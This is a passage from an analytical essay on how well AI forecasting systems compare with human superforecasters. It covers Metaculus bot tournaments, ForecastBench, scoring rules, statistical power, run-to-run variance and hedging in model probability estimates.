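Metaculus divides the prize among entrants instead of giving it all to the winner. It adds up each entrant's peer scores and pays in proportion to the square of the total, with nothing for negative totals. The squaring still makes risk attractive. A certain total of 100 and an even chance of 0 or 200 have the same average, but the average square is 10,000 for the safe option and 20,000 for the gamble. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions, because luck then has little effect on the total.

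The Brier Index has a related flaw. The ForecastBench organisers first described it as strictly proper, but readers pointed out that it is not. Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in a correction that on a single question it rewards claiming certainty, because taking the square root turns the Brier score into the distance between forecast and outcome. This incentive nearly vanishes with as few as ten independent questions. The flaw does not affect the ranking, because the organisers average the Brier scores before converting them.

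Mistaken resolutions have the opposite effect and reward caution. If 2% of questions are resolved wrongly, a forecaster who is certain that an event will not happen should still give a 2% probability to the question resolving "yes". Paleka and colleagues analysed a simple case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a 2% error rate, a forecaster who never went below 3.8% or above 96.2% would get a better average logarithmic score than one who always reported the true probability. A model that avoids extreme probabilities may therefore have learned that people sometimes resolve questions wrongly.

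The prize money goes to the people who build a bot, not to the language models it calls, but the builders' incentives can still affect the probabilities the bot submits. The best bot of late 2024, built by a software engineer named Phil Godzin, called GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Godzin's prompt explained proper scoring to the models, stressed that 0.5% is very different from 5%, and told them that they had been overconfident in the past. Builders can also adjust a model's answer afterward or train a model on tournament scores, in which case the scoring rule shapes the model directly. Training was rare that season; only one of the 13 successful bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey had done any.

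A tournament's incentives do not show whether a model reports its credence honestly, because they may not affect what the model reports. This applies both to proper scoring rules, which reward honest reports in expectation, and to contests that reward distortion.

### How many questions it takes

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) starts with an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana. Brazil wins, and the best score goes to the person who gave Brazil a 100% chance, even if that forecast was reckless. Over many matches the reckless forecaster will fall behind, but it can take a surprisingly large number of matches to tell which of two sensible forecasters is better.

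Suppose that each event has a true chance of 70%, that Dana always says 70%, and that Eli always says 60%. Dana's Brier score is better by 0.07 when an event happens, and Eli's is better by 0.13 when it does not. On average, Dana leads by 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question. The standard deviation of the difference on a single question is about 0.092, roughly nine times the average lead. After 100 questions, Eli will be ahead about 12% of the time.

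Statisticians often plan a test so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent questions this takes is roughly

n = 7.85 × (s/d)²

where d is the average difference per question and s is its standard deviation. (The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, which come from the 5% and the 80%.) For Dana and Eli the answer is about 660 questions, even though one of them is exactly right every time and the other is always wrong by ten points.

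The same formula can estimate how many questions Metaculus's matches need to detect a gap between bots and Pros. In late 2024 the best bot trailed the Pros by 8.9 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.8 to +1 over 96 questions. A forecaster who randomly said 30% or 70% about events with an even chance would, on average, trail someone who said 50% by about as much. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 49 points per question, so reliably detecting that gap would take about 240 questions. In spring 2026 the bots trailed by 1.25 points, a gap that would take about 12,000 questions to detect if scores still vary as much.

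In summer 2026 the Pros led by 0.26 points, and Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur 93.5% of the time between equally good teams. The lead and the p-value together imply a 95% interval of roughly six points on either side of zero. The result rules out a gap of 20 points, about the size of the Pros' lead in mid-2025, but either team could still be several points better than the other.

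ForecastBench has a larger question pool, but its human comparison is small. By August 2026 only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and Dominus notes that these count for as much in the overall score as their 521 dataset questions. His 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, equivalent to an index of about 73% to 80%. At the start of 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters 0.017 ahead of the best models overall. Detecting a gap of that size on market questions alone would take about 230 resolved questions for each side, assuming the models' scores vary as much as the superforecasters' do.

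This affects how to read the claim of parity made that July. The Forecasting Research Institute tested the hypothesis that the top system, from Cassi AI, was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and reported a p-value of 0.41. A value that high gives no reason to think they differ, but with so few shared standards and so few human forecasts, a moderate difference could also produce it.

In a large field, some entrants will also score well by luck. If 274 bots were all exactly as good as the Pros, we would expect about seven to beat the Pros by a statistically significant margin. Metaculus guards against this by choosing its bot team on different questions from those it uses to compare the team with the Pros.

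All these calculations assume independent questions. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox before the new year. If the disease spread widely, many of the answers would be "yes" together, so a forecaster who was right about the spread would be right many times over. Metaculus therefore gives related questions less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a figure will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each one gets a weight of

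log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three such questions together count as 1.5 questions, and a group of 64 counts as about six. The staff use their judgment to weight questions that are more loosely connected. The weights can change rankings substantially. When Metaculus applied them to a partial leaderboard in September 2024, one bot rose from 13th place to 6th, largely because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted for less. Another bot, which had answered more than 100 questions, fell from 18th to 36th.

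Even a weak correlation across a tournament's questions greatly reduces the information its scores provide. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions contain about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above ten. More questions from the same few months would still depend on the same elections and wars. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, since an entrant who gambles on one big event is unlikely to be lucky every time.

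## How accurate model forecasts have become

Metaculus has matched a team of bots against its Pro Forecasters in six seasons since mid-2024. The bots clearly lost three of the first four matches and nearly tied the last two. On ForecastBench, the best AI systems now score about the same as the superforecasters, although critics say the human forecasts are too old for a fair comparison.

### Bots against Pros

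Most matches have covered a little under 100 questions. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus simplified the rule for choosing the bot team in early 2025, and the team has since consisted of the ten best bots.

Wilson lists the bot team's head-to-head scores for all six matches. The table's last column converts each score into a percentage that shows how much less probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome than the Pros did.

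| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1, from the p-value of 0.935 | 0.3% |

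The bots seem to get worse until mid-2025, which surprised Metaculus, but the intervals are so wide that the team's true score could have been about −15 throughout that period. The intervals before and after the jump to −1.25 imply an improvement of about 19 points, give or take nine, which is too large to explain in the same way. Easier questions could account for some of the improvement, because two teams that both give 97% to the actual outcome will have similar scores.

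The teams also disagreed less on individual questions. The standard deviation of the scores, estimated from the intervals, fell from about 42 points per question in mid-2025 to 18 in spring 2026. Two teams' scores differ by 18 points when one gives the actual outcome 60% and the other gives it 72%. At the spring spread, reliably detecting a lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, compared with 12,000 at the spread of late 2024. The summer average was less certain than the spring one, so the disagreements may have grown again.

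In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bot team led by 3.47 points on numerical questions and trailed by 2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions. These samples are small, and the format of numerical questions can favor bots. A person draws a distribution on a screen, while a bot can submit one with a spike at every whole number, which scores well if the answer must be a whole number. Metaculus converts such questions to another format when it notices the problem.

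Individual Pros still have an edge over individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. The teams nearly tied despite this edge because the Pros could read one another's forecasts and comments, so each Pro's forecast already included some of what the others knew. The bots worked separately, and their forecasts were combined only when Metaculus took the median. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team in spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2.

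Larger teams did worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the bot team of 2024. The median forecast of a large field is close to that of a middling bot, which is still well behind the Pros. The near ties are therefore evidence about the best bots, but provide little evidence about what a typical builder gets from a language model.

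### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

In the first ForecastBench results, from 2024, the superforecasters clearly beat the best models. They were still ahead in October 2025, when Bastani and colleagues reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. At the time, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to do so in one or two.

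Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only those questions. The institute thinks language models may have an advantage on dataset questions because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before.

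Market questions more often require judgment about a new kind of event. In July, Cassi AI's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these too. One anonymous entry also did. The rankings alone are weak evidence, because Dominus found, after correcting for the number of tests, that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had beaten the market price they were shown. A system could therefore have come close to the top by copying the price.

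The institute based its claim of parity on the overall scores. Its one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are too high to rule out parity, but a moderate gap is also possible.

The institute said that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that the rankings could change as more questions resolved. It acknowledged that the statistical adjustment linking its 2024 superforecasts to newer questions "grows less reliable over time".

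By September the best specialised AI system had nearly matched the superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives Brier Index scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system, 62.8 for ordinary human forecasts and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning. The 68.9 is the score for the median of the superforecasters' forecasts, although Harford describes it as a typical superforecaster's score. The median is usually harder to beat than a typical individual because individual errors partly cancel out.

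Harford says that ordinary people and ordinary models score much closer to chance (50) than to perfection (100). But no forecaster can reach 100 on events that are inherently uncertain. If every event had a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who knew this and always said 70% would score only about 54.

### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026 in response to the institute's announcement, argues that the superforecasters "left the track two years ago". The superforecasters also made their ForecastBench forecasts largely alone and updated them little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

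Using old forecasts makes the comparison less certain, but it does not by itself favor the AI systems, since an error in the difficulty adjustment could help either side. The lack of discussion among forecasters is a stronger objection. Taking the median captures some of the benefit of having many forecasters, but without discussion, a forecaster who notices a fact the others missed cannot share it with them.

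Metaculus's matches avoid both problems, because the Pros answer the same questions as the bots at the same time and can discuss them. In July, Good Judgment could still point out that Metaculus had reported large leads for the Pros in all its quarterly contests. Metaculus then published the near tie from spring in September and the summer result in December. The Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, but Metaculus also selects them for their track records, so it is now harder to argue that the parity on ForecastBench comes only from its old baseline.

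Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these dataset questions in disguise, because a sports database or climate record settles them. A question can be easy to check and still hard to forecast, but both of these have long statistical histories to draw on. Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new political situations with little data, and a system could match superforecasters on questions about goals and temperatures without matching them on political ones.

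Good Judgment's example of superforecasters doing better is less persuasive. Before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, its superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance. The market was in the low 90s, and an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* was for a time below 90%. The Fed cut rates. When an event happens, a forecast of 100% beats one of 90% by only 0.01 in Brier score, and a forecaster who said 100% recklessly would have had the same advantage. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be better evidence, but the newspaper's test of the AI was a backtest rather than a live forecast.

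In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, several superforecasters who expected AI to reach the benchmark also thought that doing so would not mean much in practice. Another thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI, because it would require knowing when not to be confident.

The new superforecasts planned for the fall of 2026 should settle part of the dispute, but the institute had probably not published them by mid-November. Alexander (2026) had spoken to people at the institute and still cited the July announcement in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as the evidence for parity on ForecastBench. Good Judgment expects little from the new round if it has the same design as the last one. Top human forecasters also now use AI for research, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), so a new human baseline may partly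 reflect AI's work unless the institute restricts the tools.

### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, bots and people compete on one leaderboard. An AI system from Preseen, a forecasting company, came third in spring 2026. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on August 20, while it was still running. These were the top five:

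| Place on August 20, 2026 | Entrant | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | Human | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Human | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 |

In November, Alexander cited the Cup as one of two contests in which AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance. The fall Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

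De Neufville himself compares these results to exhibition matches. The Cup standings are weaker evidence than the near ties, partly because luck affects any large leaderboard. Metaculus also eventually shows participants on its main site the community's prediction, which bots matched against the Pros don't get to see.

### What a near tie says about credences

The best systems' probabilities contain information about future events. In Metaculus's spring season, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "yes". An entrant who knew only that figure and forecast 33% every time would have a Brier score of 0.22, or about 53 on the Brier Index. The best systems on ForecastBench, which uses different questions, score almost 16 points higher than that. They also score six points higher than ordinary people who had read the questions and thought about them.

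Models' ability to keep up with professional forecasters is evidence against the simplest version of the view that they only imitate how people express confidence. A model that had learned when "70%" sounds natural, but not which events are likelier, could not forecast that well. The result is compatible with a subtler version, in which imitating good forecasters includes imitating how they reason.

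More reasoning seems to improve forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots. Both bots in each pair used the same underlying model, but one had a higher reasoning setting, and that bot scored better in every pair. With GPT-5.1, the average peer score was 11.3 at the higher setting and 4.56 at the standard one. Eight wins out of eight would happen by chance once in 256 times if the pairs were independent tests, but they were not fully independent because they all answered the same questions. The pattern would be hard to explain if the models were just writing plausible percentages.

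How well the best systems weigh evidence is less clear, because they can also collect much more of it than people can. De Neufville thinks an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville thinks AI judgment is generally worse than human judgment, but also that judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. If he is right, a bot can tie with a Pro because it has more information, even though it uses that information less well. A forecast of 65% from such a bot would be accurate by human standards but still not the probability its evidence supports.

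Most tournament questions also ask only whether something will happen. A person who can estimate the chances of an election result and of a stock market crash can usually also say how likely the crash would be if a particular party won. Alexander reports that the institute tested models on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test.

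Models that match the best human forecasters can also share their mistakes. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. A single miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance do happen, and a run of misses about AI may come from one shared error about how fast the field is moving. A contest between people and bots cannot detect such an error, because it lowers both sides' scores equally.

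## Variation between repeated forecasts of the same question

A bot that forecasts the same question twice will usually give two different numbers. Tournament results don't show this variation, because each entrant submits one forecast per question and many bots average several runs before submitting. Anyone treating a stated probability as a model's credence needs to know how much the runs differ and why.

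### Why runs differ

A model's forecasts of the same question can vary partly because it samples tokens, so two runs can start their reasoning with different words and arrive at different numbers. Rewording the question can also change the forecast, because it gives the model different text to continue.

Runs that search the web can also find different evidence. In Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, each agent chooses its next search based on the results of earlier ones, so a small early difference can grow. Alur and colleagues found that some runs missed a key fact, some relied too heavily on the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened), and some produced an outlier by chance.

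The starting point of a forecast can matter a lot, as a question about Apple's share price shows. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports four systems' forecasts of whether the shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The paper's own system, AuditForecast, began with a statistical model. The shares stood at $296.71, so they had to rise by 1.1%, and they typically moved by about 1.5% a day. This gave a chance of about 24%, which the system lowered to 19% after considering other news.

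Another system used the same underlying model, GPT-5.4, but did no such calculation. Its response cited the previous day's close of $297.84 and the shares' recent failure to stay above $300, and gave a probability of 43%. OpenAI's o3-deep-research estimated a 30% to 40% chance of a large enough rise, then used 50% as a neutral starting point and answered 45%. The smaller o4-mini-deep-research relied mostly on reports of record highs several days earlier and answered 75%. The shares did not close above $300. These were four different systems, but runs of a single system can differ in the same ways.

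A system may find the same evidence each time it forecasts a question but use it differently. On one day in April 2026, news of an Iran ceasefire drove a broad rise in share prices. The news often appeared in AuditForecast's search notes, but the system adjusted for it in only about half of its forecasts for that day.

### Same evidence or different evidence

When two runs disagree, the reason matters for the study of credences. Different evidence can justify different forecasts, but two runs that read the same articles should agree.

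Let *p* be a run's forecast and *e* the evidence it found. The variance between runs then has two parts:

Var(*p*) = E[Var(*p* | *e*)] + Var(E[*p* | *e*])

The total variance among repeated forecasts is the average variance among runs that found the same evidence plus the variance that comes from finding different evidence. Suppose half of the runs find an important article and average 30%, while the other half miss it and average 50%. Within each half, the forecasts have a standard deviation of five percentage points. The total variance is 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125, which is a standard deviation of about 11 points, and 80% of that variance comes from differences in the evidence found.

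A researcher could measure the split by saving the articles from one run and giving them to the model again several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same kind of formula for a different split, between variance across a test's questions and variance across repeated answers to one question.

### What the variation costs in accuracy

Variation between runs worsens the Brier score by an exact amount. Suppose a system forecasts one question *n* times, giving *p*₁ to *p*ₙ with mean *p̄*, and the outcome is *o*. Each run's error is the sum of its distance from the mean and the mean's own error:

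p_i − o = (p_i − p̄) + (p̄ − o)

Squaring this gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(p_i − p̄)(p̄ − o). The distances from the mean add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel when we average over the runs. That leaves

(1/n) Σ (p_i − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + (1/n) Σ (p_i − p̄)²

When a model forecasts the same question several times, the average Brier score of its forecasts equals the Brier score of their mean plus their variance. For example, if two runs give 60% and 80% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, while the mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If the event does not happen, the two runs average 0.50 and the mean forecast scores 0.49. The difference is 0.01 in both cases, which is the variance of the two forecasts.

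We can estimate the spread between runs from published scores alone. On a set of ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.1182 for a single run and 0.1140 for the mean of ten. The difference of 0.0042 is the variance between runs, and its square root gives a typical spread of about 6.5 percentage points. If the forecasts followed a bell curve, two runs on the same question would differ by about seven points on average.

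The estimate is rough because the identity requires the average score of all ten runs, whereas Alur and colleagues scored one randomly chosen run per question, which could have been better or worse than average. Elsewhere in the report, they give the single-run score as 0.1199, which would put the spread at 7.7 points.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a simpler system in which GPT-5.1 searches the web. A single run scored 0.1517 and the average forecast of ten runs scored about 0.1417, which implies that forecasts of the same question had a spread of about ten percentage points. Both tests were backtests, so some of the spread could come from runs that happened to find a leaked answer.

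### How many runs are enough

If the runs are independent, averaging *n* of them divides the variance by *n*. We can use this to estimate the AIA Forecaster's scores for other numbers of runs. In the table, the scores for one and ten runs are measurements, and the rest are calculated from the formula.

| Runs averaged | Expected Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1182 | 0% |
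| 2 | 0.1159 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.1145 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1140 | 90% |
| 15 | 0.1138 | 93% |
| No limit | 0.1135 | 100% |

Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern on 1,610 prediction-market questions, using 50 runs for each. The score improved sharply from one run to five, and only a little more from five to 15. They chose ten runs as a cautious standard. Taking the median, or dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, worked about as well as the plain mean.

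Using ten runs raises the Brier Index only slightly, from 65.6% to 66.2%. That gain can still matter near the top of a leaderboard, where the best systems are less than a point apart.

Averaging cannot remove an error that every run shares. Averaging ten runs would not have helped the bot that misjudged Nvidia's market value in 2024 if every run had used the same wrong figure.

### Studies that found stable forecasts

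Three other studies seem to show that repeated answers hardly vary. Cao and colleagues ran AuditForecast five times on 50 Polymarket events. The standard deviation across runs averaged 4.1 points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and was below ten points on 94% to 96% of the questions.

These figures are closer to the AIA Forecaster's than they look. Cao and colleagues averaged the standard deviations, whereas the Brier calculation averages the variances and then takes the square root, which gives more weight to questions where the runs disagree widely. For example, if 19 of 20 questions have a standard deviation of three points and the other has one of 25, the average is 4.1 points and 95% of the questions are below ten, just as in AuditForecast's results, but the Brier calculation would give 6.3 points. Both systems could produce similar forecasts across runs on most questions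 and very different ones on a few.

AuditForecast's scaffold also makes its runs more alike. It has to choose a statistical model where one fits, look up the inputs and calculate a starting probability before it considers other news, and a formula with the same inputs always gives the same answer. For questions about share prices, it chose the same type of model 92% of the time, although it took its estimate of the shares' volatility from different sources.

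In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of real companies and rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They made three identical calls for each of 6,075 past survey responses. Differences between survey responses accounted for about 96% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between identical calls accounted for only 4%. The standard deviation across the three calls averaged 2.2 points.

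The 96% share depends on how widely the items differ from one another, so it does not by itself show much greater stability than in the AIA Forecaster. If a system's average forecasts were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, differences between questions would account for about 95% of the variance even with a run-to-run spread of 6.5 points. The standard deviation of 2.2 points is better evidence of stability. However, an optimism rating is not the probability of an event, and many of the prompts included the officer's earlier ratings and an instruction to rely heavily on them.

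In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave five models on Prophet Arena the same news and market prices for 100 events and tried four wordings of the prompt. No model's Brier score changed by more than about 0.01, and the researchers concluded that the models were robust to wording.

Forecasts can still vary when the score is stable, because one wording can do better on some questions and worse on others. Yang and colleagues also scored the average of the four forecasts, which beat the typical single wording by 0.0015 to 0.0035, depending on the model. That implies a spread of roughly four to six percentage points among the four forecasts, which includes the effect of token sampling as well as wording.

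| Study | What the researchers repeated | Evidence | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | Ten runs | Each run searched | About 6.5 to 8 points |
| Yuan and colleagues | Ten runs | Each run searched | About 10 points |
| Cao and colleagues | Five runs | Each run searched for a model's inputs and other news | 4 points (average standard deviation) |
| Yang and colleagues | Four prompt wordings | Same news and market prices | About 4 to 6 points |
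| Graham and colleagues | Three identical calls | Web search, often with past ratings | 2.2 points on an optimism scale (average standard deviation) |

The spread in Prophet Arena is smaller than in the two systems that searched freely, as we would expect if searching adds variation. But the models and questions also differed, and the market prices may have made the Prophet Arena forecasts more alike, so we cannot measure the effect of search by subtracting one spread from another. Prophet Arena's forecasts still had a spread of four to six points with the same evidence, so differences in what the runs read do not explain all of the variation.

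### Noise in people and in models

In 2021 Satopää and colleagues published the BIN model, which analyses forecasting errors in terms of bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low, as when a person adds five points to every forecast. Information is the variation in a forecaster's answers from question to question that correlates with the outcomes, and reading the relevant news increases it. Noise is the variation that doesn't correlate with the outcomes, such as variation caused by mood.

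Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied the BIN model to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b. They trained copies of it on resolved questions, rewarding each copy with a different proper scoring rule. They then gave every copy the same 965 new questions, with news summaries in the prompt, and sampled five forecasts per question.

The copies trained on the logarithmic score and the Brier score were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.1653 and 0.1648, compared with 0.1861 before training. The BIN analysis attributed much more of the logarithmic-score copy's improvement to lower noise, while the Brier-score copy gained mainly in information. Turtel and colleagues found the same contrast when they retrained both copies from other random starting points. A model's noise therefore depends partly on how it was trained, and two models with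 the same score can differ in noise. A noisy model with good information is a reasonable choice for someone who can average many runs, but a steadier model is better for someone who will act on a single forecast.

Noise in the BIN model includes more than variation between runs. If a model misreads a question the same way every time, its runs will agree, but the error can still count as noise if it is unrelated to errors on other questions. The copy trained on the logarithmic score kept its advantage in noise when Turtel and colleagues replaced single samples with the median of five. The median removes much of the variation between runs, so some of the noise probably came from errors that were repeated across runs.

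Turtel and colleagues leave the comparison with human forecasters to future work. A fair comparison will be difficult because a model can answer the same question ten times with no memory of its earlier answers, while a person will often remember their first answer. Researchers can more easily measure how much people differ from one another, but this is different from how much one person's answers vary. In the survey that Graham and colleagues used, officers' answers in the same quarter had a standard deviation of 16.5 points, compared with 2.2 points between repeated calls for the same simulated officer.

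Ten runs of one model are a poor substitute for forecasts from ten people. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) describes combining forecasts as first removing any bias and then averaging out the noise. Averaging runs does only the second step, and all the runs share the same training. Ten people have read different things and made different mistakes, so their average can also combine information that no one person had.

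### What the credence would be if runs differ

Suppose a model forecasts the same question many times, and its forecasts are mostly between 50% and 70%, with a mean of 60%. Its credence could be the forecast from a single run, the mean of all the runs, or something that only the whole distribution describes, and these possibilities imply different predictions.

If each run has its own credence, a run's forecast should guide what the model does later in that conversation. A run that forecasts 50% should not pay 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, even though most other runs would. Runs that found better evidence should also be more accurate. The AIA Forecaster provides some support for this, since it scored slightly better when another agent investigated the disagreements between runs than when the system averaged them. This view works well when the runs have read different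 things. It is less attractive when they have read the same articles, because the model would then have many different credences with no difference in evidence to justify them.

If a model's credence is the mean of its repeated forecasts, each run is a noisy reading of one stable state. With the evidence fixed, a run's distance from the mean should not help predict the outcome. The mean should also predict the model's choices in new conversations better than a single run does. Smolin and Wilder's experiment fits this answer fairly well, because a single stated probability from the best models was so informative that averaging had little noise to remove.

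The mean's better score is not evidence for this answer, because the variance identity guarantees that the mean will score at least as well as the average run, even if the forecasts come from ten strangers. Averages are also more coherent because, mathematically, averaging can never make contradictions between related forecasts larger than they are in the typical run. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs, these contradictions fell by roughly 40% to 55%. If the runs found different evidence, their mean is not the right forecast for any one set of evidence. It may also be too cautious for all the evidence combined, which is one reason forecasters sometimes move averages closer to 0 or 1.

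Treating the whole distribution as the credence keeps information that the mean discards. A model that always gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is in a different state from one that gives 20% half the time and 80% the other half, although both average 50%. Philosophers sometimes describe an undecided person with a range of probabilities instead of one number, and the spread between runs might serve as that range for a model. If so, the spread should be wide when the evidence is thin or conflicting and should narrow as better evidence arrives. The model might also refuse both sides of a bet whose price is inside its range.

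One problem with this answer is that the spread, like the frequency of sampled answers, depends on the temperature setting. A low temperature would make the runs agree more without making the forecast any better supported.

Some ways of reading a credence from the distribution also work badly in practice. Yang and colleagues asked each model for a yes-or-no prediction ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as its probability. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.239 with this method, compared with 0.165 when it stated a probability, and the other four models also did much worse. Yang and colleagues partly blame the fact that ten answers only allow steps of 10%. That cannot be the main reason, because using ten answers instead of an unlimited number adds only the variance of the share to the expected Brier score. This variance is *q*(1 − *q*)/10, where *q* is the long-run share of "yes", so it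 is at most 0.025. With unlimited answers, GPT-5 would still have scored about 0.214 or worse.

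## Hedging toward middling probabilities

Many people who build forecasting bots complain that language models hedge, meaning they state probabilities closer to 50% than the evidence or the model's own information warrants. Some researchers report instead that models are overconfident. To compare the two claims, we need a measure of how bold a set of forecasts is.

### The calibration slope

Take all the events to which a forecaster gave probability *p*, and let *q* be the share of them that happened. If the forecaster's errors follow a regular pattern, a straight line often relates the two numbers in log-odds:

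ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A logistic regression of outcomes on forecast log-odds estimates an intercept, *a*, and a slope, *b*, called the calibration slope. A calibrated forecaster has an *a* of 0 and a *b* of 1. If the slope is above 1, likely events happen more often than forecast and unlikely ones less often, so the forecasts are too close to 50%. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. A negative *a* means the forecasts are generally too high.

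Cara's 60% forecasts came true 80% of the time and her 40% forecasts came true 20% of the time, which gives a slope of 3.4. A forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time and whose 10% forecasts come true 25% of the time has a slope of 0.5.

Ana always said 50%, so nobody can fit a slope to her record. She was not hedging, because she had no information that would justify another number. A forecaster with a little information might stay between 40% and 60% and still have a slope of exactly 1. Middling probabilities are therefore not enough to show hedging without a comparison with outcomes.

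Many bots are also designed to avoid forecasts of 0% and 100%. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, 38% of the prize winners in the fall 2025 bot tournament kept their forecasts between a set minimum and maximum, and they tended to score better than the winners who did not. The likely reason is that a very confident forecast on one misread question can wipe out a season's gains.

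A cap affects only forecasts near 0% or 100%. Events that a capped bot puts at 95% may happen 99% of the time, while its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. Leaving out the capped forecasts would return the slope to 1. A cap can even improve calibration. Suppose a bot arrives at 99.9%, but there is a 2% chance that it misread the question, in which case yes and no are equally likely. Its forecast should then be 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 98.9%.

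### Evidence that models hedge

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early report of hedging. Its system gave news summaries to GPT-4 and averaged six forecasts per question. The system beat the crowd on questions where the crowd was unsure, but it rarely gave low probabilities and lost where the crowd was nearly certain. It also fell behind as questions approached their resolution, and the researchers suspected that it kept hedging as the evidence became decisive. The system was well calibrated overall, and its remaining error was mostly underconfidence.

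The late losses could also be due to breaking news that the crowd saw and the search missed. Some of the caution may have come from training. Three of the six forecasts came from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained on forecasts that beat the crowd. To prevent overconfidence, they discarded any training forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's.

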